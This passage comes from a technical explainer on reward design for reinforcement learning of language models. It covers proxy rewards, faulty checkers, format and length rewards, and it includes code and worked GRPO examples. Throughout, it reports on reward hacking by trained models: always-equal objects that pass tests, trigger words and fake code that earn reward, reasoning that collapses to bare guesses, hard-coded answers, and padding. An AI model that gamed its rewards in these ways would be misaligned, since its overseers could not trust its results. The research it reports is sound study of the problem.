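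Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study methods that sample several completions and select among them. They distinguish four patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. One method, soft best-of-n, picks among the n completions at random, with an adjustable preference for high proxy scores. They show that its best setting is where the covariance of true quality and proxy score reaches zero. The same condition marks the peak in accuracy near t = 7 in the empty-box table. Finding that point requires some measurements of true quality.

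Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) observed the second pattern in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, where they trained coding models on an incomplete set of tests with known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that evaluates as equal to any expected output. The pass rate on these tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

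For a proxy learned from comparisons, the amount of data limits how much optimisation can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more true quality and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. The logarithm makes data an expensive remedy, since doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.7 to log M. Their proof treats the qualities of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, but the formula also fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. It doesn't apply to a hand-written rule such as the box reward, which has no comparisons to learn from.

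### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Nearly every useful proxy can be hacked, so it is more practical to ask how far training can safely optimise one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before training. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

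One example is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But when researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely, while the cars stuck behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The box reward's correlation with accuracy is 0.53, which is their covariance, 0.13, divided by the product of their standard deviations, 0.49 and 0.50. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows how this correlation affects the gain when a model imitates its own successes. Imitating only boxed completions raises accuracy by 22 points, or 39% of the 55 points available from imitating only correct ones. The 39% is the correlation multiplied by 0.74, a factor for how much each reward varies relative to its average.

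Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. With both changes measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

Here χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of the distance between two policies. It is the average, over completions from the new policy, of the new probability divided by the old one, minus 1. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a different bound by finding the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation:

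true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

If a new policy boxes every completion under the original box reward and keeps the relative proportions of the boxed completions, each boxed completion becomes 1.67 times as likely, so χ² is 0.67. The first bound guarantees a gain of 12 percentage points. The second guarantees 22 points, which is the actual gain, because the squared proxy gain is also 0.67 and so the penalty is zero.

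If the new policy writes only empty boxes, χ² is 999 and neither bound guarantees anything. The KL divergence between the old and new policies is 0.5 in the first case and only 6.9 in the second. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising χ² mainly because it rises much more than KL divergence when a rare behaviour becomes common.

In their language model experiment, true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty, but rose to 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. Using either penalty mattered far more than which one was used, as the difference between them was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues train the policy directly against the worst consistent reward. This gave better worst-case results than the earlier method in five simulated environments.

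Neither bound covers behaviour the base policy never produces, and a shortcut it rarely produces is easy to miss when estimating r. If 0.1% of all completions are empty boxes, a designer who checks 200 completions by hand has an 18% chance of seeing at least one.

### Random errors and systematic errors

A reward that disagrees with the goal makes two kinds of error. It accepts some wrong answers, which are false positives, and rejects some right ones, which are false negatives. If errors strike at random, the model can't learn to cause or avoid them. They only weaken the signal. Gupta and Joshi summarise the effect in one number:

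J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The covariance between reward and correctness is J times what it would be with a perfect checker, so training still pushes towards right answers as long as J is above zero.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random checker errors with systematic ones, which depend on a feature of the completion. The models had to add and subtract several decimal numbers, as in "332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = ?". For each run, the team added one kind of error to an accurate checker. Most runs lasted 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four completions per question. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of single attempts that are correct, on 500 new questions.

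| Checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
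| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points short after training with random rejections. Systematic rejections did little harm because the models learned to avoid whatever caused them. In an extreme test where the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector.

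Systematic acceptance was much worse. When "Certainly" earned the reward, the models began with the word and then usually reasoned as before. Soon nearly every completion earned a reward of 1, and learning plateaued. When "python" earned the reward, the models wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output. In one example, this gave about −33 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

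Exact tilting wouldn't cause such a collapse, since right answers and "python" answers both earn a reward of 1 and would keep their relative proportions. The collapse likely happened because a model can learn to write code more easily than to be right. Code with the word "python" earned the reward every time, while ordinary reasoning at first earned it about one time in five.

Runs with a less reliable trigger fit this explanation. When "python" triggered the false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely, and Qwen began to recover after about step 100. When it worked half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with an accurate checker. Once a model is right more than half the time, it gets more reward from ordinary reasoning than from a trick that works half the time.

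To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues calculate a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that completions containing it would get from a perfect checker. It has the same sign as the covariance between the trigger and correctness. They tested 51 three-word phrases, each in its own training run. Four of them show the pattern:

| Phrase that earns the reward | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
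|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Rewarding the two phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus, since it also encouraged useful work. "Reason step by" was common and associated with wrong answers, and the model ended up repeating the prompt, which contains those words. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers but was less common. The model learned to solve the problems without it, and rewarding the phrase did no lasting damage.

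In another experiment, too, the effect of a faulty checker depended on whether the model found the fault. A Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect.

The initial error rate was a poor guide to the outcome. When the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one on both sides, training plateaued. When it accepted them on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the models learned to guess consistently too high or too low. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes another problem, which affects rewards that aren't limited to 0 and 1. A bad output can slow training even if its reward is below that of the best output, as long as its reward is above the current average.

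Using an accurate checker for one step in every ten made most plateaus temporary. Preventing the "python" collapse required an accurate checker every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### From faulty checkers to reference-free rewards

All of these checkers used the right answer and made mistakes only where the researchers had added them. The lesson also applies to reference-free rewards, because GRPO uses all rewards in the same way. A reward for boxes is, in effect, a correctness checker with systematic errors. Of every 100 completions in the first table, it accepts 20 of the 55 wrong ones and rejects 5 of the 45 right ones. Its J is therefore 0.53, slightly better than that of a checker that accepts a random half of wrong answers.

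The two rewards stop behaving alike once training starts. If the errors are random, J stays the same, and the model can keep improving until nearly all its answers are right. But a model trained on the box reward learns to box everything, so every wrong answer earns the reward and J falls to zero.

Reference-free rewards also lack a protection that Egashira's checkers had. "Let me verify" faded because right answers without the phrase also earned the reward, and the model became good at producing them. If the phrase alone earned the reward, a right answer without it would get 0 and a wrong answer with it would get 1. Gupta and Joshi add that errors become systematic when there is no independent source to expose them.

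## Rewards for format

The reward for boxed answers belongs to a larger family. A format reward runs a parser or a search pattern over the completion and checks only its structure:

R(completion) = 1 if the completion has the required structure, otherwise 0

*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) uses this definition. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, reports that some teams give −1 instead of 0 for a failure. If format is the only reward, GRPO computes the same advantages either way, so the choice matters only when the format reward is added to others.

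Many later teams adapted the format reward in *DeepSeek-R1*. The team prompted R1-Zero to reason between "think" tags and then answer between "answer" tags. The reward checked for the "think" tags. The team wanted to mark off the reasoning so that people could read and analyse it, and deliberately prescribed nothing about its content. For mathematics, the model also had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could find it.

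The main practical use of a format reward is to help a program find the answer in a completion. A completion may run to thousands of words and mention dozens of numbers, and the program can't check the answer without first locating it. The reward doesn't depend on the answer's value or on whether the reasoning supports it.

### Strict, soft and partial matches

Small differences in the pattern change which malformed completions still earn the reward. The code below scores completions that should contain a reasoning block followed by an answer block.

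```python
import re

def block(name):
    return rf"<{name}>(.*?)</{name}>"

PATTERN = re.compile(block("think") + r"\s*" + block("answer"), re.DOTALL)
TAGS = [f"<{slash}{name}>" for name in ("think", "answer") for slash in ("", "/")]

def strict_match(text):
    return 1.0 if PATTERN.fullmatch(text.strip()) else 0.0

def soft_match(text):
    return 1.0 if PATTERN.search(text) else 0.0

def tag_credit(text):
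    return 0.25 * sum(text.count(tag) == 1 for tag in TAGS)
```

The strict version requires the whole completion to match the pattern. The soft version accepts the pattern anywhere in the completion, and the third version gives a quarter of a point for each of the four tags that appears exactly once.

| Completion | Strict | Soft | Per tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning block, then answer block | 1 | 1 | 1 |
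| The same after an opening "Certainly!" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, followed by pages of garbled text | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Closing answer tag missing | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Answer block before reasoning block | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both blocks empty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the third row shows, a model could add any amount of garbled text after its answer without losing credit under the soft or per-tag versions. The strict function also accepts garbled text after the answer if a second closing answer tag follows it. Requiring a full tag-count score as well would prevent this.

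Partial credit helps when a model rarely gets the whole structure right, because a completion with three tags then earns more than a completion with none. *Balanced Thinking* (Perek, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.25 for each tag in its correct place, which is stricter than counting tags. *TwiSTAR* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) grades a system that recommends products by writing their codes. A code in exactly the right form earns 1, something resembling a code earns 0.2, and anything else earns −1.

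In *From Reasoning to Code*, Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2026) combine all three kinds of match. They trained models to write Prolog, a logic programming language, with separate tags for the reasoning, the program and the query that runs it. Each required tag adds 0.125 to the reward, an exact match to the template adds 0.5, and code that a search pattern can extract adds another 0.5. A query inside the program block subtracts 0.5 because it would cause errors when the program runs.

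These format rewards add up to as much as 1.625, while a correct result adds 1. The reward falls by 1 for a wrong result, by 0.5 for a program that doesn't run, and by 0.1 for one that returns nothing within five seconds. With perfect formatting, a correct program earns 2.625, a program that doesn't run earns 1.125, and one that runs but gives the wrong result earns 0.625. If a group contains no correct program, GRPO therefore favours code that doesn't run over code that runs but gives the wrong result.

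Other formats need other checks. The JSON score for the email task accepts any object with a field named "summary", including one whose summary is an empty string. For boxed answers, the following function at least requires something inside the last box:

```python
def boxed(text):
    found = re.findall(r"\\boxed\{([^{}]*)\}", text)
    return 1.0 if found and found[-1].strip() else 0.0
```

This rules out the empty box that scored highest in the earlier calculation, though a box containing a question mark would still pass. The function also rejects fractions typeset in the usual way, because they put more braces inside the box. A model could avoid that penalty by writing 1/2 or 0.5.

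A designer can also set a minimum length for the reasoning. Cao and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a reasoning block of at least 20 characters and −1 otherwise, so a single four-word sentence can be enough.

### The signal at full compliance

If k of n completions pass the check, GRPO gives them these advantages:

- Completions that pass: +√((n − k) / k)
- Completions that fail: −√(k / (n − k))

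For a group of eight, this gives:

| Completions that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no failures |

Some programs divide by n − 1 instead of n when computing the standard deviation. *Video-ToC* (Tan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) derives the advantages for that version, in which a single failure among eight gets −2.47 and each pass gets +0.35.

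As failures become rarer, each one gets a larger penalty, but fewer groups contain one. If 90% of responses follow the format, about 57% of groups of eight contain at least one failure. This falls to 7.7% at 99% compliance and 0.8% at 99.9%. In all the other groups, the eight rewards are equal, so the format reward is close to saturation.

Adding a format reward to a correctness reward mainly separates wrong answers from unreadable ones. For example, a group might contain four right answers, three wrong answers in the right format and one completion from which the program can't extract an answer. With correctness alone, the rewards are four ones and four zeros, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Adding 1 for format changes the advantages to +0.90 for the right answers, −0.54 for the readable wrong ones and −1.98 for the unreadable one. Once every completion follows the format, the format reward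 raises each total and the average by 1, so the advantages are the same as with correctness alone.

### Whether models need a format reward

*Video-ToC* compares training with and without a format reward. Tan and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter model for answering questions about videos to imitate 1,000 worked examples in the required format. They then trained it with GRPO on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, running this second stage once with the format reward and once without it.

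| Training | MMVU | MVBench | VideoMME | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without format reward | 66.1% | 65.0% | 58.6% | 100% |
| With format reward | 66.2% | 64.7% | 58.6% | 100% |

Accuracy on the three video benchmarks hardly changed. The team explains that the model had already learned the format from the worked examples and that the prompt described it in detail. The correctness reward enforced the format too, since a correct answer outside the answer tags could earn no reward.

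A model doesn't always need to imitate examples to learn a format. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes training that began from a base model, which had only learned to predict text. The reward was 1 if the text between the answer tags matched the stored answer and 0 otherwise. With a suitable prompt, the model usually produced the right format from the start, and the correctness reward soon reinforced it. The team also warns that more complicated rewards could leave room for gaming.

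A separate format reward is easier to justify when the model rarely produces a readable answer. Suppose only 1% of completions follow the format, and 20% of those are right. A group of eight then has a 1.6% chance of containing a completion that earns the correctness reward, but a 7.7% chance of containing one that earns the format reward. With the format reward, the model gets its first useful signal about five times as often. Pennino and colleagues use their format rewards as an early signal that leads the model to write code they can run.

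Some format failures persist even with a format reward. Perek and colleagues trained three models that read images as well as text, first by imitation and then with GRPO, weighting the tag and answer rewards equally. On questions about diagrams, the share of completions without answer tags fell below 0.1% for all three models. On school science questions, it fell from 4.8% to 2.9% for one model and from 2.9% to 2.7% for another, but rose from 2.3% to 2.6% for the third. These figures don't isolate the effect of rewarding format, because the team did no runs without the tag reward and the answer reward also depended on the tags.

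The points above apply to tasks where a separate reward scores the answer. Without a correctness reward, nothing enforces the format indirectly, so the designer has to reward it directly or do without it. Rewarding format alone can also raise accuracy in mathematics, under conditions that a later section examines.

### The nine-token collapse

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) report that a model gradually began to write correctly tagged reasoning blocks that contained no reasoning. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model two research ideas and asked which would do better on a given benchmark. The model was supposed to reason first and then write "Answer:" with its choice. It earned 3 points for a correct choice and lost 3 for a wrong one. The reasoning tags and the word "Answer:" each added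 half a point if present and subtracted half a point if missing.

Near step 24,000 of training with a variant of GRPO, the completions became very long and the reward dropped sharply. The completions then shrank to nine tokens and stayed at that length, while the reward recovered to about its earlier level. The model was writing only the tokens needed for the format and the choice.

The reward scheme may explain this. A completion that reached the 3,600-token limit without an answer could earn at most −3, while a blind guess in the right format would earn 4 or −2, for an average of 1. The nine-token completions therefore scored higher than those that ran out of tokens, and going back to reasoning would raise the reward only if it improved the choice.

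Reasoning may not have improved the choice much on this task. The same base model reached 77.1% accuracy when the team trained it by imitation to give only the answer. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone reached 72.7%, though Mule and colleagues don't specify whether they measured this before or after the collapse. A third model, which imitated examples of reasoning first and kept reasoning throughout reinforcement learning, reached 71.4%. In all three results, a comparison counts as correct only if the model picks the right idea in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%.

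The team first tried to prevent the collapse with a penalty for completions under 600 characters and a tenfold larger KL penalty. The model then repeated three or four sentences before giving its choice. It worked better to show the model examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. As few as 170 examples from published papers were enough for it to keep writing coherent arguments. Under a second variant of GRPO, however, a model with the same preparation shortened its reasoning over time and often gave superficial reasons, such as that one idea was "more recent" when the prompt contained no dates.

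Pennino and colleagues found a similar problem in Prolog programs. Their smaller models in particular often wrote computed values directly into a program instead of the rules for computing them. Such a program can have all the right tags and return the right result, and so receive the full rewards for format and correctness, even though it would fail if the numbers in the problem changed.

### How strict formats narrow exploration

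Strict format rewards can also hinder learning. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained ten base models on school and competition mathematics. It found that rigid format rewards, such as requiring the answer in a box, limited exploration and lowered the accuracy that models eventually reached, especially in models that were initially poor at following instructions. The team therefore rewarded only correct answers, and average accuracy across its mathematics benchmarks rose for all ten models. It also gave some of the weaker models simpler prompts, because complex ones often made their training unstable.

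A penalty for missing format can make sound reasoning less likely. Suppose a right answer in a box earns 1, a wrong answer in a box earns 0, and any completion without a box earns −1. A weak model writes eight completions. Three solve the problem without using a box, four fail without using one, and the last puts a wrong guess in a box. The wrong guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so training discourages the three correct solutions. A program that also looked for answers outside the box could have rewarded them.

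The template's complexity also matters. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts for training a model to answer questions about images. One required separate headed sections for an image description, a rationale, numbered steps and a final answer. The other asked only for reasoning between tags and an answer in a box. The reward hardly rose with the long template, and completions stayed at around 380 to 400 tokens, while with the short one the reward climbed and completions shrank to under 100 tokens.

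Phan and colleagues conclude that the long template was too hard to learn without worked examples. The two runs required different kinds of reasoning as well as different formats, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference in results. It is still a reason to ask for no more structure than the scoring program needs.

### When the user asks for a format

Users sometimes ask for a particular format, and a program can check exactly whether a response follows an instruction such as "use no commas" or "mention the warehouse exactly once". IFEval, a 2023 benchmark from Google researchers, contains about 500 prompts with 25 kinds of checkable instruction, including word limits, required keywords and JSON output. The Tülu 3 recipe showed that the functions used to grade such a benchmark can also serve as rewards.

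Good results on a fixed set of instructions may not carry over to others. The Allen Institute for AI tested this in 2025 by building IFBench, which has 58 new constraints, and found that many models with high scores on IFEval did much worse on it. Reinforcement learning on a wider range of constraints improved results, which suggests that a training environment should vary the kinds of constraint as well as the numbers in them.

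Most users want a good answer as well as compliance. Suppose the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of the supplier's email, with the word "warehouse" exactly once and no commas. Here are three possible completions:

- Useful: "The delivery will come on Friday. Please send the new warehouse address by noon on Wednesday."
- Vague: "The supplier wrote about a warehouse. There is a delivery too."
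- Useful, with a comma: "The delivery will come on Friday, not Tuesday. Please send the new warehouse address by noon on Wednesday."

The checker gives the first two responses a 1 and the third a 0. If a judge also rates their quality at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the total rewards are 1.9, 1.2 and 0.9.

| Completion | Advantage, checker only | Advantage, checker and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | +0.71 | +1.35 |
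| Vague | +0.71 | −0.32 |
| Useful, with a comma | −1.41 | −1.03 |

If a format checker is the only source of reward, training reinforces a vague summary as strongly as a useful one when both pass. If vague sentences are easier for the model to fit to the constraints, they will pass more often, and training will lower the quality of the summaries while improving compliance.

The IFBench team observed such a trade-off in its trained models, which sometimes satisfied the constraint at the expense of the task. The team proposed adding the score of a reward model trained on human preferences. Tülu 3 reports a fall in average benchmark scores, but this is weaker evidence because the training mixture also contained mathematics.

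*DeepSeek-R1* likewise added a format reward to the score of a learned reward model for general requests in its last stage of reinforcement learning. The team limited these preference-based rewards to the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward gaming.

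## Rewards for length

When a user asks for exactly 100 words, a program can check the reply by counting. Designers may also use length rewards when the prompt doesn't specify a length, to keep completions under the token limit, make a model reason for longer, or make it stop sooner. Each purpose needs a different formula. The program can count characters, words or tokens in the whole completion or in one part of it, such as the reasoning block.

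### Hitting a target length

The simplest reward falls with the distance from the target. The toy example in Hugging Face's older guide uses this formula:

reward = −|20 − number of characters|

A completion of 20 characters earns 0, and each character above or below 20 lowers the reward by 1, so a completion of 15 or 25 characters earns −5. Suppose the prompt asks when the supplier's delivery will come, and the correct answer is Friday. "The day is Friday." has 18 characters and earns −2, while "The day is Thursday." has 20 and earns 0. The wrong answer gets the higher reward because "Thursday" is two letters longer than "Friday".

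This reward has no lower bound, so one very long completion can make the differences among the others in its group negligible. If four completions have 20, 25, 25 and 5,000 characters, GRPO gives the first three almost the same advantage, about +0.58, even though only the first hits the target. The length score in the email task avoids this because it never falls below 0. But every summary of 200 words or more scores 0, so the model can't learn that 210 words is better than 400.

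Other designs change how fast the reward falls. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, trained a model to classify memes and explain each verdict in about 100 words. They scored the length of the explanation with a bell curve:

reward = exp(−(words − 100)² / (2 × 20²))

Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, trained models to write step-by-step instructions, and took the target from the length of a stored reference text. If r is the length of the completion divided by the length of the reference, the reward is 1 for any r from 0.8 to 1.2. Outside that band it is

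exp(−5 × (|r − 1| − 0.2) / 0.8)

The table compares the three formulas for a target of 100.

| Length | Email task | Bell curve | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 120 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 140 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.000004 | 0.007 |

The band suits tasks where the exact length doesn't matter. The bell curve drops quickly near the target and is almost flat far from it. An explanation of 180 words earns 0.0003, which is practically the same as the reward for 200 words once the designer adds other rewards. A model that starts far from the target would therefore get little guidance. Kmainasi and colleagues first trained their model to imitate stored explanations, which can bring it close enough to the target for changes in length to affect the reward noticeably.

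The target length can also vary between prompts. Length-controlled policy optimisation, the method behind the 2025 model L1, puts a token budget in each prompt and combines a reward for a correct answer with a penalty for missing the budget. The penalty needs no reference answer, because it depends only on the length of the output and the budget in the prompt.

### Keeping completions under the limit

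Every training run sets a maximum number of tokens per completion, and a completion that reaches it stops mid-sentence, often before giving an answer. A designer could subtract 1 from the reward of any completion longer than, say, 4,000 tokens, but the penalty would then jump from 0 to 1 with a single extra token.

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, replaces the sudden drop with a ramp. If L is the length of the completion, M the maximum and C the width of the ramp, the penalty is

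- 0, if L is at most M − C
- (M − C − L) / C, if L is between M − C and M
- −1, if L is above M

With M at 4,000 and C at 1,000, a completion of 3,000 tokens has no penalty. One of 3,250 gets −0.25, one of 3,500 gets −0.5, and one of 4,000 gets −1.

*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* applies the same ramp to a different problem. Its team at the Chinese company Tencent trained models on general requests and used a reward model to score the answers from −5 to 5. Without a length penalty, the answers quickly grew longer while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. The team therefore set L to the length of the answer minus the length of the reasoning, with M at 2,048 and C at 1,536. An answer can be up to 512 tokens longer than its reasoning without a penalty. If it is 1,280 tokens longer, the penalty is −0.5.

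A second penalty applies when the answer itself exceeds 1,024 tokens. The answer then loses 0.00025 for every token it contains, including the first 1,024, so the penalty jumps from 0 to about −0.26 as soon as the answer passes that length. Above 4,096 tokens the penalty is fixed at −1, which is slightly milder than the −1.024 at exactly 4,096. Neither penalty grows after reaching its cap, so a model that has passed both caps can add more text without further penalty. A model can also avoid the first penalty by padding its reasoning.

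The penalties worked when the training data also included mathematics and science questions with checked answers. The reasoning and the answers then gradually grew longer together. When the team trained on general requests alone, with the length penalty still in place, both lengthened sharply after about 50 steps, and the team stopped the run at about 150.

### Encouraging longer reasoning

A designer who wants more reasoning can set a minimum length. Kmainasi and colleagues gave full credit to any reasoning block of length 150 or more, and below that reduced the credit along one side of a bell curve. A length of 100 earns 0.61, a length of 50 earns 0.14 and an empty block earns 0.01. Reasoning beyond the minimum earns nothing extra, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to exceed it.

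*Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2025) also sets a maximum length. It trains small models to answer questions about charts, and gives a reward of 1 for completions of 150 to 400 tokens and 0 for all others. The reward drops abruptly at both ends of this range, so a completion of 149 tokens earns 0, the same as one of 10 tokens.

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, used a smooth curve that rises to a peak and then falls. They trained models on mathematics problems using only format and length rewards, and came close to the accuracy of training on correct answers for most models. In code, their length reward is

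```python
def length_curve(tokens, limit, peak=0.5):
    x = min(tokens / limit, 1.0)
    if x <= peak:
        return 1 - (1 - x / peak) ** 2
    return 1 - 2 * ((x - peak) / (1 - peak)) ** 2
```

The limit was 3,072 tokens, so the default peak was at 1,536. The team also tried a version with two straight lines, 2x up to the peak and 3 − 4x after it.

| Share of the limit | Curve | Straight lines |
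|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One quarter | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| One half | 1 | 1 |
| Three quarters | 0.5 | 0 |
| All | −1 | −1 |

A completion earned an additional reward of 1 if it contained a valid mathematical expression in a box. Without one, its total reward could not exceed 0, however good its length. A completion that hit the length limit before giving a boxed expression earned −1.

Moving the peak within a wide range made little difference. The table shows the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on three mathematics benchmarks after training with different rewards.

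| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Curve, peak at 0.4 | 56.5% |
| Curve, peak at 0.5 | 56.8% |
| Curve, peak at 0.6 | 55.4% |
| Curve, peak at 0.8 | 57.4% |
| Straight lines, peak at 0.5 | 51.0% |
| Format only | 51.6% |

The 2024 AIME, one of the benchmarks, has only 30 problems, and each model answered each problem once. A single AIME problem therefore moves the average by 1.1 points, so the differences between the four curves could easily be chance. Extreme peaks did cause problems. With the peak at 1.0, completions soon approached the limit and ran out of tokens. With the peak at 0.1, completions shrank throughout training, and accuracy fell after an early rise.

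Xin and colleagues conclude that the exact formula isn't important, because the straight-line length rewards came close to the 53.0% that the model reached when they trained it on correct answers. But the straight-line rewards did no better than the format reward alone, so the result fits equally well with this version of the length reward adding nothing.

### Padding

A reward for length can produce more text without more reasoning. The risk is greatest when the reward has no peak. Xin and colleagues tested an earlier design that adds the length, as a share of the limit, to a reward of 1 for a correct answer:

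reward = L / limit + (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0)

A model that normally uses a quarter of the limit and is right half the time earns an average reward of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. If it fills the whole window and never gives an answer, it earns 1 every time. Padding therefore earns more unless the model is right more than 75% of the time at its normal length. In the experiment, completions grew rapidly, and by step 54 the limit had cut off 52.9% of them. Accuracy fell severely because many of these completions never reached a conclusion.

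A peak or a maximum stops responses from growing, but models can still pad them. Some of the *Chart-RVR* models reached the minimum length by adding line breaks or repeating the same step several times. Sinha and colleagues saw this mostly early in training, in small models that didn't yet reason reliably and suddenly had to write much more. In some runs the model never recovered.

The team now gave a reward of 0.5 to completions of at least 100 tokens and the full reward of 1 to those of at least 150. A model that usually wrote 80 tokens could therefore get a partial reward by adding one more step. The team also gave a reward of 0 to any completion with more than five line breaks in a row. That rule doesn't catch repeated steps, but the complete set of rewards also compared the reasoning with a stored example, which may have made repetition less rewarding.

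Xin and colleagues also measured repetition, using the length of the longest passage that occurred more than once in each completion. Repetition was high at the start, when the model often wrote one box after another, but it fell sharply within 15 steps and stayed low for the rest of the run. Some completions were still repetitive. In response to a puzzle about two dog walkers, the model kept writing that it would solve the equation step by step again, and went through the same lines each time.

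The completions in this experiment grew by 14% in the later part of training, and words such as "wait", "check" and "however" became more common, especially on hard problems. Accuracy rose over the same period. But the team found that such words don't always go with better results, so these changes don't necessarily show deeper reasoning. On some hard problems, the model switched between approaches without finishing any of them.

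A program can easily detect line breaks and exact repetition, but not whether a new sentence contributes to the solution, which is what the designer wanted to reward.

### Encouraging shorter answers

Long reasoning costs money and time, so many designers want a model to solve the same problems with fewer tokens. Most of the rewards described so far need only the completion and a fixed limit. Rewards for brevity usually need the stored answer as well. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, describe the common form:

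- 1 − γ × length, if the answer is correct
- 0, if it is wrong

Here γ (gamma) is a small number that sets the price of each token.

Wrong answers earn 0 whatever their length. If they also lost reward for every token, the shortest wrong answer would score highest in a group with no correct answers, and the model would learn to give up early, as it would with the reward for taking few turns.

Penalizing length only in correct answers creates a different problem. Take a group with two correct answers, of 600 and 1,000 tokens, and two wrong ones. With γ at 0.0005, the rewards are 0.7, 0.5, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.3. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the correct answers have advantages of 0.4 and 0.2. Without the length penalty, both would have 0.5. The 600-token answer loses 0.1 even though it is shorter than the average correct answer, which has 800 tokens. This happens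 because the wrong answers have no length penalty, which lowers the group's average penalty to that of a 400-token answer. A correct answer of more than 2,000 tokens would have a reward below 0, which is less than a wrong answer gets.

Peng and colleagues propose a method, DDCA, that scores correctness and length separately. It measures how far each correct answer's length lies above or below the average of the correct answers, in standard deviations, and converts this number z into a score between 0 and 1:

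s = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

It then subtracts the average s of the other correct answers and multiplies the result by the fraction of answers in the group that are correct. Finally, it multiplies this by a constant β and subtracts the product from the advantage for correctness.

Suppose three of eight completions are correct, with lengths of 400, 600 and 800 tokens and scores of 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77. Subtracting the mean of the other two scores from each gives −0.41, 0 and +0.41, and multiplying by 3/8, the fraction correct, gives −0.15, 0 and +0.15. The shortest answer therefore gains 0.15β and the longest loses 0.15β. If the group had contained only these three correct answers, the gain and loss would each have been 0.41β. The pressure to be brief is therefore weaker on harder problems, where a smaller share of completions is correct.

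The team trained DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 2,470 competition problems. The table gives accuracy and average length on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and on the 2025 AIME.

| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
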